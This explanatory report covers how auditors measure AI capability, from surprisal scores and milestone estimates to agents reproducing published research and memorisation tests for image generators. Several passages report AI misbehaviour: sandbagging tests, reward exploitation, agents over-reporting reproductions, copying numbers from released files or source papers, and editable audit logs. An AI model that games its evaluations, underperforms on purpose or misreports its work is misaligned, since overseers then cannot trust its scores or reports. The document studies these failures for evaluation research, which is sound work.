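Auditors can also test whether a model is willing to sandbag, which doesn't require knowing its full ability. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers harmless data-analysis questions but is told that they measure its ability to falsify research. The model is also told that it has answered 10 questions correctly so far, and that any model with more than 10 correct answers will be trained to remove that ability. If it then fails a question it could otherwise answer, this shows that it will sandbag under some conditions, but not that it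 did so on any other test. The model is also told that it needs a low score to remain in use, which an obedient model might take as an instruction to score low.

Training on correct answers is hardest to apply when nobody knows the correct answer, as in much scientific research. The study of weak supervision examined a related problem, in which the only available teachers were weaker than the model they were training. Training on a moderately weaker teacher's answers recovered nearly all of the hidden performance. When the teacher was much weaker, the researchers had to add reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the models learned to exploit mistakes in the marking instead of solving the problems.

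Those experiments used maths, science and programming problems whose final answers the researchers could check independently. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were short and needed only one step. In a long research project, a model would have many more chances to introduce an error that looked accidental, such as reading the wrong data file, and a weaker supervisor might reward the result anyway. If auditors have a correct answer but can't train the model, they can measure how likely the model is to write that answer.

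## Measuring how close a model is to a known solution

If one model gets a single line wrong in each of 20 attempts at a programming task and another never finds the right file in its 20, both get the same pass-or-fail score. Auditors who have a working solution, called a reference, can compare the models by measuring the probability each assigns to it.

### From probability to bits

The probability of a long text is tiny, so researchers often use its logarithm. The surprisal of a reference *r*, given the text *x* that comes before it, is

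$$S(r) = -\log_2 P(r \mid x)$$

and its unit is the bit. A text with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each extra bit halves the probability. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of a whole solution is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. For example, the 50-token target described earlier, which a model would reproduce about once in 194 attempts, costs 7.6 bits.

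Longer texts usually have a higher surprisal, and different models split the same text into different tokens. To compare models fairly, researchers divide the surprisal by the text's length in bytes (in most program code, one character is one byte). The result is in bits per byte, and lower is better.

Suppose an action is 50 bytes long and a model's loss on it is 0.2 bits per byte. The total loss is 10 bits, so the model would write exactly that text about once in 1,024 (2¹⁰) samples. At 0.1 bits per byte, the total would be 5 bits, and the model would write it about once in 32 samples. These figures assume that sampling follows the model's own probabilities, but many systems adjust those probabilities to favour likely tokens.

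For a 1,000-byte action, the same two rates give 200 bits and 100 bits. In practice, neither model would ever write the exact text, so for long solutions the score is useful only for comparing models.

### Finding the step that solves the task

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, used surprisal to help developers choose which model to train further. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a language model to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and use tools. Because post-training is expensive, developers want to know in advance which base model will become the best coding agent, a system that reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own.

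Testing the base models directly doesn't answer this. The researchers ran six of them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems where a fix counts if it passes the problem's tests. Five solved nothing, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose post-trained version scores 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen 3.5 35B, solved 20.2%, although its post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six. The base models often couldn't write a valid tool command, so their programming ability hardly affected the result. Qwen probably did better only because it was more familiar with the format.

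Surprisal avoids this problem because, as *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) points out, researchers can read probabilities from a base model even if it doesn't reliably answer questions in the expected format.

Yu and colleagues took their references from successful runs by three strong models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. The runs covered three sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Pro and DeepSWE. Most steps in a run are a poor target, since another agent might explore the project in a different order or tidy up differently afterwards. The researchers therefore replayed each run and used the task's tests to find the decisive step:

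$$T^* = \min\{\,T \in C : V(P_{\le T}) = 1\,\}$$

*C* is the set of steps that change code, *P*≤ₜ is all the changes up to and including step *t*, and *V* is 1 if those changes pass the tests. The decisive step is the first one after which the tests pass. The action at that step is the target, and everything before it is the brief.

Running the tests is slow, so the researchers didn't test every step. They repeatedly halved the range in which the decisive step could lie, which works if the tests keep passing after they first pass. If an agent fixed the problem, broke the fix and then repaired it, the search might pick the repair instead of the original fix.

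The researchers then gave each base model the earlier steps and measured the probability it assigned to the decisive action. They excluded the tool commands' fixed punctuation and labels from this measurement so that unfamiliarity with the format would not lower a model's score.

### Predicting performance after training

The test covered ten base models whose post-trained versions score between 38.8% and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each predictor's ranking of the base models and the ranking of their post-trained versions. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a separate set of command-line tasks. The first four predictors use runs from DeepSWE, so their tasks differ from those used for the final scores.

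| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the decisive action | 0.964 | 0.833 |
| Surprisal of all steps | 0.915 | 0.809 |
| Completing the task from the decisive step (32 attempts) | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| Choosing the working fix from four options | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| RepoBench XFirst (completing code in a larger project) | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 | 0.523 |
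| MBPP (writing short programs) | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| HumanEval (writing single functions) | −0.394 | −0.571 |

Surprisal predicted the ranking far better than the tests of short programs did. One reason is that the base models' MBPP scores all fell between 67% and 86%, which made it hard to distinguish models that later differed by more than 40 points.

The advantage over the better alternatives is less certain. With ten models, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.988, so the difference between 0.964 and 0.915 reflects a shift of only a few places. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.85 to 0.99 for the decisive action and 0.40 to 0.96 for RepoBench. Both ranges are too narrow because the models are not all independent, with three from NVIDIA's Nemotron family and two that are versions of DeepSeek V4.

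APTBench, an older test designed for base models, also did well. Its software questions reached 0.879 and its research questions 0.903, although Yu and colleagues found that 43% of the software questions didn't have a single correct answer. If a test with that many faults can rank these models almost correctly, their order may not be very hard to predict.

The developers also post-trained their models in different ways, which could have affected the final ranking. To control for this, the researchers gave three of the base models identical further training. The resulting scores were 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. The base models' surprisal on the decisive actions from SWE-Pro had been 0.149, 0.100 and 0.092 bits per byte, respectively, so ranking them by lowest surprisal gave the correct order. With actions from DeepSWE, however, the same method put one pair in the wrong order.

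Memorisation could also lower surprisal, because a model that saw a fix during training would assign it a higher probability. This is a bigger concern for SWE-bench Verified, which dates from 2024, than for DeepSWE, whose tasks are newer and original. The correlation was higher on DeepSWE, so memorised fixes probably don't explain the result.

### Familiar code that doesn't work

A model can assign low surprisal to a working fix without being able to tell it from a broken one. Changing one character can break a program while hardly affecting the probability of the text. Yu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether models can tell the difference. Each question contained the decisive action and three alternatives that failed the tests at the same point.

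When the researchers took the option with the fewest bits per byte as each model's answer, the ten models averaged 26.9% accuracy on the DeepSWE questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When the models saw all four options together, reasoned briefly and chose a letter, they averaged 41.1%.

Surprisal can therefore rank models well while being almost no help in identifying which of four plausible fixes is correct. This is likely because a better model assigns lower surprisal to competent code in general, including competent-looking code that fails. The writing style of the three models that produced the runs could also matter, since a base model trained on similar text would assign lower surprisal to their actions.

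To give credit for any working solution, the researchers also let the base models take over at the decisive step. Each model could write up to three actions per attempt, and the result was checked with the task's tests. With 32 attempts at each of 120 DeepSWE tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 45.8% and the weakest model, Nemotron Nano, solved 2.5%.

The models needed considerable help with format to produce these results. In a small trial, supplying the opening characters of a command raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50%. The testing software could also produce false failures. When the servers were overloaded, unanswered requests looked like failed attempts, and one model scored zero. It scored 34.7% when the researchers reran the test.

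### Splitting a task into milestones

Earlier researchers estimated how close a model was to success by giving it a head start or human help. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, wanted to estimate success rates too low to measure directly. Their milestone method divides a task into stages and starts the model at the beginning of each one, as if it had already completed the stages before. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product

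$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$$

where *M*ᵢ means that the model has completed milestone *i*. Suppose a task has three milestones and the model passes each 10% of the time. It would complete the task once in 1,000 attempts, so 100 full attempts would probably all fail. With 100 attempts at each milestone, researchers would see about ten successes at every stage and could estimate the small overall rate.

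In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could complete at least occasionally. They ran each task from start to finish 100 times to measure the true success rate, and ran each milestone 100 times. The table also includes estimates based on expert help.

| Task | Measured success | Milestone estimate | Expert-help estimate |
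|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Double then double | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

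The milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and for seven the measured rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. Some of those seven were only slightly outside it, which chance could explain, since the measured rates also came from only 100 runs. The errors for the scavenger hunt and freon tasks are much too large for chance to explain.

The multiplication was sound, since the estimates fitted nine of the ten tasks when the researchers counted only runs that passed every milestone in the right order. The method went wrong because models often reached the correct answer by another route. In the scavenger hunt, 79% of runs ended with the right answer, but only 46% passed all the milestones in order.

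### What an expert's choice adds

When a model couldn't get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had an expert guide it. At each step the model generated *N* possible actions, which the researchers sorted from most to least probable. The expert chose the first one that seemed likely to make progress, and the model continued from there.

Choosing one of *N* options supplies at most log₂ *N* bits of information, because that is enough to specify any one of them. The choice can also multiply the chance of progress by at most *N*, because if a fraction *p* of the model's possible actions would help, the chance that at least one of *N* samples helps is at most *Np*. With 16 samples, the limit is 4 bits per choice, so 20 choices could supply up to 80 bits.

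Phuong and colleagues used a different formula, which assigned log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits when the expert chose the *i*-th action on the list. The first action counted as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the sixteenth as 8.1, about twice the limit for one choice among 16. They converted a total of *B* bits into an estimated success rate of 2⁻ᴮ.

Højmark and colleagues tested this formula with 16 actions per step and three guided runs per task. The estimates were far too low and had little relation to the measured rates. The main fault is that the formula counts at least 1 bit per step, which halves the estimate each time even when all 16 actions would have worked. In the task "double then double", the model only has to submit a number and keep doubling it. The model completed this task 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which matches eight choices at 1 bit each (1/256).

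Changing how bits are converted to success rates would not fix this, because two tasks can have the same total number of bits but very different success rates. For example, someone could add trivial steps to an easy task until its total matched that of a hard one.

### When every attempt fails

The milestone method can also produce a very low estimate from very few runs. In "Implement paper", one of the tasks used by Phuong and colleagues, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 failed all ten unguided attempts at each of four milestones. The researchers reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 for the chance of completing the task in one trial.

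Ten failures at one milestone are compatible with a success rate of up to about 31% (at 97.5% confidence). The limit for the whole task is so much lower because it multiplies four uncertain rates, which are unlikely to all be near their maximum. The limit so depends heavily on the assumption that the model must pass all four milestones, and that assumption often failed in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

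Repeated attempts also change the risk. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make before the same 40 failures no longer guaranteed a completion risk of at most 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, and that it has no other route to the goal.

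### Other correct solutions

Surprisal has the same weakness as milestones, because a reference is only one way to solve a task. The total chance of success adds up the probabilities of all correct solutions, and the reference *r* is one of them:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} P(y) \;\ge\; P(r) = 2^{-S(r)}$$

A low surprisal therefore guarantees a minimum chance of success, but a model may still be able to solve the problem when the surprisal is high. Suppose a fix has 1,000 equally good versions that differ only in variable names and comments, and the model writes each with a probability of 1 in 2,000. Any one version has a surprisal of about 11 bits, yet the model writes a correct fix half the time.

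*Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the difference a precise meaning. If *p* is the chance of success, the logarithm of *p*/*P*(*r*) measures how far always copying the reference is from the model's own mix of correct solutions. In the example with 1,000 versions, this is about 10 of the 11 bits, so nearly all of the surprisal comes from the choice of wording.

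The guarantee also applies only to the part of the task in the reference. In a coding run, the decisive action comes after another model has explored the project and perhaps found the fault. A base model may easily produce the last edit from that point but be unable to get there on its own, so a guarantee about the whole task would also have to include the surprisal of the earlier steps.

### Models with secret probabilities

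Many companies let users see a model's text but not its probabilities. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) could report its probability-based score only for the 46 models whose providers released those probabilities.

Some services give partial access, listing only the most likely next tokens, such as the top 20. If a token in the reference isn't on the list, an auditor knows only that it is no more likely than the last one listed. This sets a minimum for the token's surprisal, but the auditor needs a maximum to guarantee some chance of success.

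Auditors who can see only a model's text output can estimate the probability that it produces the reference solution by sampling. This is feasible when the probability is 2^-10 (10 bits), but at 30 bits they would need about a billion samples to see one copy. A better option is to let the model continue from partway through the reference solution and check whether its own solution works, as Yu and colleagues did.

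Developers can calculate surprisal for their own models, and two have published related figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes average surprisal on ordinary text as a shared measure of progress. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), OpenAI's figures cover 13 base models, scored on code from the company's own projects. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the measurement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a similar curve for Anthropic but cautions that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. An average over ordinary text also doesn't show how close a model is to solving any particular task.

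### Estimating an elicitation gap

For short solutions, surprisal can give a minimum for the elicitation gap. Suppose a test allows 20 attempts and the reference solution has a surprisal of 10 bits, which means the model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it on each attempt. The chance of an exact copy in 20 attempts is only about 2%, so the model may well fail. With 1,024 attempts that chance rises to 63%, and the chance of passing could only be higher, because other correct solutions would also count.

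For long solutions, this minimum is too small to be useful. A 1,000-byte action at 0.092 bits per byte, the best of the three scores in the identical-training experiment, has a total surprisal of 92 bits. Auditors can still use surprisal to decide which of several failing models to examine first, but not to estimate how much any model's score would rise with better elicitation.

Surprisal doesn't bypass refusals or sandbagging either, because both can change the probabilities it is calculated from. A model about to refuse will give the first words of a solution a low probability, and a password-locked model may do the same for the whole solution. The surprisal of each token could help to distinguish the two. If surprisal is high for the opening words and low for the rest, the model may be refusing a task it could complete. If surprisal is high throughout, the auditor can't tell sandbagging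 from inability without another method, such as training the model on a demonstration.

Post-training can teach new skills as well as bring out existing ones. The identical training that Yu and colleagues gave three base models used 16.8 billion tokens, which is enough to do both. The 80-point difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro's base and post-trained scores on SWE-bench Verified therefore can't all count as hidden ability. But the base model finished 45.8% of the DeepSWE tasks from the decisive step without any further training, so it could already write many of the final fixes even though it had scored zero.

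## Published research results that AI agents tried to reproduce

Very different code can produce the same result, so auditors can also give an AI agent a paper, let it run the experiment, and compare its number with the published one. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 machine-learning papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major conference.

### Choosing the claims

The researchers started with a random sample of 1,000 papers. A language model read each one, picked out its central claim and checked whether its code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) were public. The researchers dropped papers that had no experiments or lacked essential material, then checked a pool of 200 by hand and chose the final 100 from it.

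Each target was fixed before any agent ran. It consisted of the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting a published paper's central claim, and the number that experiment produced. For example, one paper on adapting a vision-language model reports 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite photographs.

In 62 of the papers, the agent has to match a published value to within the tolerance given in the paper, or to within 5% if none is given. For the satellite photographs, any result from about 75.4% to 83.4% would count as a match under the 5% rule. In most of the other papers, the agent has to beat a baseline (21 papers) or reach a threshold (14).

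The agent received the paper's source text, any supplement, links to whatever the authors had released, and the target number, but not the settings that produced the number. It had to work out those settings from the paper, install the software, and run the experiment within a budget of 8, 32 or 96 hours on a high-end graphics processor (GPU).

Four models attempted each paper once: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The table shows how often they succeeded.

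| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent | Reproduced, all four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% | 23% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% | 22% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% | 10% |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these rates don't show what the strongest systems can do.

### Auditing the runs

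The agents' own reports were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the audit confirmed 73. MiniMax claimed 43 and the audit confirmed 10, while DeepSeek underreported its results, claiming 19 when the audit confirmed 27.

The auditor, another language model called Claude Sonnet 5, graded each run from 0 to 10. It traced every reported number to the command that produced it and checked that the agent had run the right experiment. It sometimes recalculated a result from saved outputs, but it never reran an experiment. A grade of 8 or more counted as a reproduction, and a run with an invented or copied number got a 0.

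Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's grades. The auditor's agreement with them on which runs counted as reproductions had an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. If the people had also passed 73 runs, about 60 of those would have been runs the auditor passed. That is good enough for comparing large groups of runs, but the auditor's verdict on any single run could easily be wrong.

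### Why the runs failed

A language model then read the record of each run and gave it one main label. The table covers all 400 planned runs, including four that never started.

| Main label | DeepSeek | Qwen | MiniMax | Muse Spark | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 27 | 13 | 10 | 22 | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the tolerance | 26 | 16 | 7 | 27 | 76 |
| Wrote its own version and never checked it | 13 | 16 | 27 | 7 | 63 |
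| Ran the wrong experiment | 9 | 11 | 16 | 10 | 46 |
| Measured the wrong model, data or scale | 6 | 4 | 13 | 15 | 38 |
| Stopped before producing a number | 2 | 19 | 6 | 4 | 31 |
| Could not get the software working | 1 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 24 |
| Never launched the experiment | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Reported a number that came with the code | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| No label | 13 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 28 |

The 76 runs that missed the tolerance are 19% of all runs and 20% of the 372 labelled runs. The table lists 72 reproductions instead of 73 because the labelling model labelled one run that passed the audit as "measured the wrong model, data or scale".

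Qwen and MiniMax reproduced similar numbers of results, 13 and 10, but failed in different ways. Qwen often started experiments that ended without producing a number. MiniMax more often wrote its own version of a method and never compared any part of it with the paper. In one run, the paper's baseline scored 61.4% and MiniMax's copy scored 54.2%. MiniMax noticed the gap but kept building on the faulty copy, and finished at 40.8% against a target of 65.9%.

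DeepSeek and Muse Spark also had similar totals. Muse Spark measured the wrong thing 15 times and DeepSeek 6 times, but 13 of DeepSeek's runs have no label, and those could reverse the difference. The difference between Qwen and MiniMax in experiments that ended without a number is more reliable, because MiniMax would have 8 to Qwen's 19 even if both of MiniMax's unlabelled runs ended that way.

The prompt told agents to test any rewritten method against something the authors had released, so missing instructions don't explain the unchecked work. Failed runs used an average of 29% of their budget, so a lack of computing time doesn't explain most of the failures either. In one of them, MiniMax scored 39% against a target of about 46%, considered another run that would take about 2 hours, and stopped with 31 of its 32 hours left.

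An agent that gives up early may be more capable than its result suggests, so further attempts, or a program that makes it resume work, might raise these rates. Salunkhe and colleagues ran the models in very simple software to keep the comparison fair. The results are therefore a weak measure of the best each model could do.

### How far to trust the labels

The human graders checked the auditor's grades but not the labels, so nobody has measured how often the labels are right. The labelling model also saw the auditor's verdict and reasons, so its labels aren't an independent check on the audit. The researchers reread and relabelled 36 runs whose original label was not one of the nine or contradicted the verdict. If two people labelled the same sample of runs, how often they agreed would show how well defined the categories are.

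Giving each run one label also hides combinations of causes. In one experiment, Qwen had to switch off an optional feature, but the released code misread "False" as "True", so the feature stayed on. Qwen found the error, but then reported its result as if the feature had been off. The label "wrong experiment" is fair, but it leaves out the fault in the released code that started the problem.

Another run with the same label looks more like a fault in the test. DeepSeek evaluated the paper's released object-recognition model and got 46.3%, exactly the published figure. The auditor gave the run a 4 because the target's hidden settings were for training the model. But the prompt's instructions were to evaluate a released model, not retrain it, when that evaluation was the paper's main result. The researchers' estimate of 0.64 GPU-hours for this target also looks far too low for training.

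### Failures that belong to the paper

The released code for a technique called LayerNorm Scaling converted the technique's name to lower case and then looked for it in capitals, so it never applied the technique. DeepSeek found the mistake by comparing the code with the copy in the paper's supplement, and corrected it before training. A less careful agent could have run the code unchanged and tested the wrong method.

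Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people reproduce the papers on the same computers, so they can't separate the agent's mistakes from chance, differences in hardware or errors in the paper in the 76 runs that missed the tolerance. People also fail at this work. In one long effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, only 162 of 255 papers could be reproduced without the authors' code.

Repeated attempts by independent teams can help show whether the agent or the paper is at fault. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 ICML papers. An automated judge counted 266 papers as fully reproduced and 23% as having at least one false or disputed claim. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so one failed attempt is weak evidence against either the agent or the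 paper.

### PaperBench and other tests

*PaperBench*, which OpenAI published in 2025, tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 papers from 2024. To deal with unclear papers, OpenAI asked their authors to help write the marking schemes, which divided the work into 8,316 separately marked tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test*, agents had twelve hours and could search the internet but not use the authors' code.

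In 2025, the best agent on PaperBench, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists 63.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The page lists no other models and gives no details of the test conditions, so this score is neither a reliable record nor fairly comparable with the 2025 one. PaperBench also gives partial credit, so 63.5% doesn't mean that the agent reproduced 63.5% of the papers.

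*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still score well below the maximum on a newer set of replication tasks, which allow one hour on a single GPU.

Rerunning code that already works is much easier. *CORE-Bench Hard* tests this skill, and its developers have declared it solved. Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher when they replaced the software around the model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and higher still when they corrected some grading errors by hand. The earlier score understated the model's ability because of both poor elicitation and faulty grading.

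### Successes that show no ability

Auditors can also overestimate a model, because an agent can match a target without obtaining the result itself. In nine RECLAIM runs, the agent's main failure was to report a number that came with the authors' files. Typically, it ran the experiment, missed the target, found a better number in the released code and reported that instead. Such a number would match the paper even if the paper were wrong. All nine runs involved papers with released code, since the other papers had no such files to copy from.

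Copying from memory is harder to catch. All four models came out after the papers, so they may have learned the papers' code during training. If an agent fixes a program from memory and then runs the experiment properly, the audit counts the result as a genuine reproduction. This risk is lower for papers without released code, which may partly explain why agents did worst on them.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from a task about sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that sorts any input. Each comparison looks at two positions and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. The agent had to search for the shortest network for 16 inputs.

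The task description identified a known network of 60 comparisons as the best possible, and the full network is publicly documented. The agent wrote down this network and received the maximum reward of 1.0. The record of its work shows no sign of a search, although the task was supposed to measure the ability to find such a network.

The task comes from *AutoLab* (2026), a set of long research and engineering tasks with strong safeguards against cheating. Safeguards that protect files and test programs can't stop a model from using what it already knows.

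Shao and colleagues distinguish between a shortcut that is available and one that an agent uses. In another AutoLab task, the agent could have read the expected answers but wrote a genuine program instead. The study found weaknesses in 24 of the 36 AutoLab tasks, but this does not mean that agents cheated in all 24.

On Frontier Science, a set of research questions from OpenAI, agents earned credit through a shortcut in 331 of 494 passing runs, usually by finding the paper behind the question and copying its solution. A language model classified the runs. On 53 runs that people had also labelled, it detected 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions.

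To measure how much a shortcut inflates a score, Shao and colleagues subtract the score without it from the score with it:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.403. However, the agents that found the paper may also have been more persistent or had easier questions. Rerunning the same questions with the source papers blocked would give a better estimate of how finding the paper affects scores.

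### Making recall less useful

Auditors can use targets that are too new for the model to have learned, or targets that are kept private. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that researchers can rebuild it each year from new conference papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* reports that agents do worse on more recent papers, and suggests this is partly because the training data contains less about them. Reproducing recent papers also tends to take more computing power, so recall may not explain the whole difference. Private targets stay out of training data longer, but outsiders can't check them.

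Auditors can also change details so that a remembered answer no longer works, as the researchers did when they replaced the characters' names in television synopses. For the sorting task, auditors could forbid some of the comparisons in the published network. In another test, an agent had to work out which variables in a data set caused which others, but the program that made the data always listed causes before effects. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables would remove this shortcut.

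Altered research targets take more work to prepare. If auditors change the data in a published experiment, the published number no longer applies, and someone has to run the original method on the new data to find out what number the agent should get.

Auditors can also check how the agent reached its answer. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) treats an agent's final message as insufficient evidence. Its system records the work and runs checks before the agent can mark a result as matched. Such records must be secure. In RECLAIM, agents could edit the logs that the auditor relied on, and the system could not have detected the change.

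Process checks work best when honestly deriving a result would leave visible evidence of the work. Finding a 60-comparison network from scratch would normally take a long search, so the absence of a search was strong evidence that the agent had recalled the network. Process checks are less useful for a single line of code, because a remembered line looks the same as one the agent has just worked out.

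### How close unrelated attempts come

A model's output can match a target closely enough to look memorised when it isn't. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) studies this problem in image generators. The "null" is the range of similarity scores to expect if the model has memorised nothing. An auditor needs that range to tell whether a score is unusually high.

They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 61 pictures that other researchers had identified as memorised. For each one, they generated pictures from prompts known to trigger it, typically 21, and took the median similarity to the original.

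A simple test is whether the generated pictures resemble the original more than they resemble random pictures. When Majhi and Bagchi tried this test on 2,365 control pictures that the model had not memorised, it misclassified 596 (25%) as memorised. This happens because the captions describe the pictures. Given a caption about a red kettle on a stove, a competent generator will draw something closer to that photograph than to a random one, whether or not it has memorised the photograph.

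A fairer comparison uses the captions of pictures that the model has not memorised, and measures how close its attempts come to those pictures. If *s* is the similarity for the suspect picture and *s*ⱼ is the similarity for control *j* out of *N*, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : s_j \ge s\}}{N + 1}$$

where # means "the number of". If 2 of 300 controls match their pictures at least as closely as the suspect does, *p* is 3/301, or about 0.01. A small *p* means that such a close match would be unusual without memorisation.

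With 300 controls, this test identified 36 of the 61 pictures as memorised, using a procedure that limits the expected share of false alarms among the pictures identified to 5%. When Majhi and Bagchi used the closest attempt instead of the median for each suspect and control picture, they identified about 46. The model seems to copy some pictures only occasionally, which has little effect on the median.

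The same problem affects tests of whole generators. An older test checks whether generated pictures are closer to the training pictures than other real pictures are. It flagged 10 of 24 generators that had copied essentially nothing. If a generator produces mostly typical pictures, they will be close to many real ones, including some it was not trained on.

To correct for this, Majhi and Bagchi repeatedly shuffled which real pictures counted as training pictures and which as unseen, and recalculated the result each time. A generator that has copied nothing should give similar results however the pictures are labelled. Combined with a count of near-duplicates, this method detected all four generators that had copied and flagged none of the 24 that hadn't. Auditors need the training pictures to use this method, and outsiders often can't get them.

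Research targets need a similar control, because an experiment without the new technique may also come close to the published number. For LayerNorm Scaling, the target was a perplexity of 25.76 (perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better). The same paper reports 26.73 for the ordinary method, which is within 4% of the target and would pass under a 5% tolerance.

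DeepSeek measured 24.93 with the technique and 25.07 without it, and the audit counted the run as a reproduction. Both numbers are within 5% of the target, and the one without the technique is closer. The technique improved the result by 0.14, compared with the published 0.97. The auditor noted this difference but did not treat it as a failure. Requiring agents to reproduce the improvement as well as the final number would make a match much more informative.
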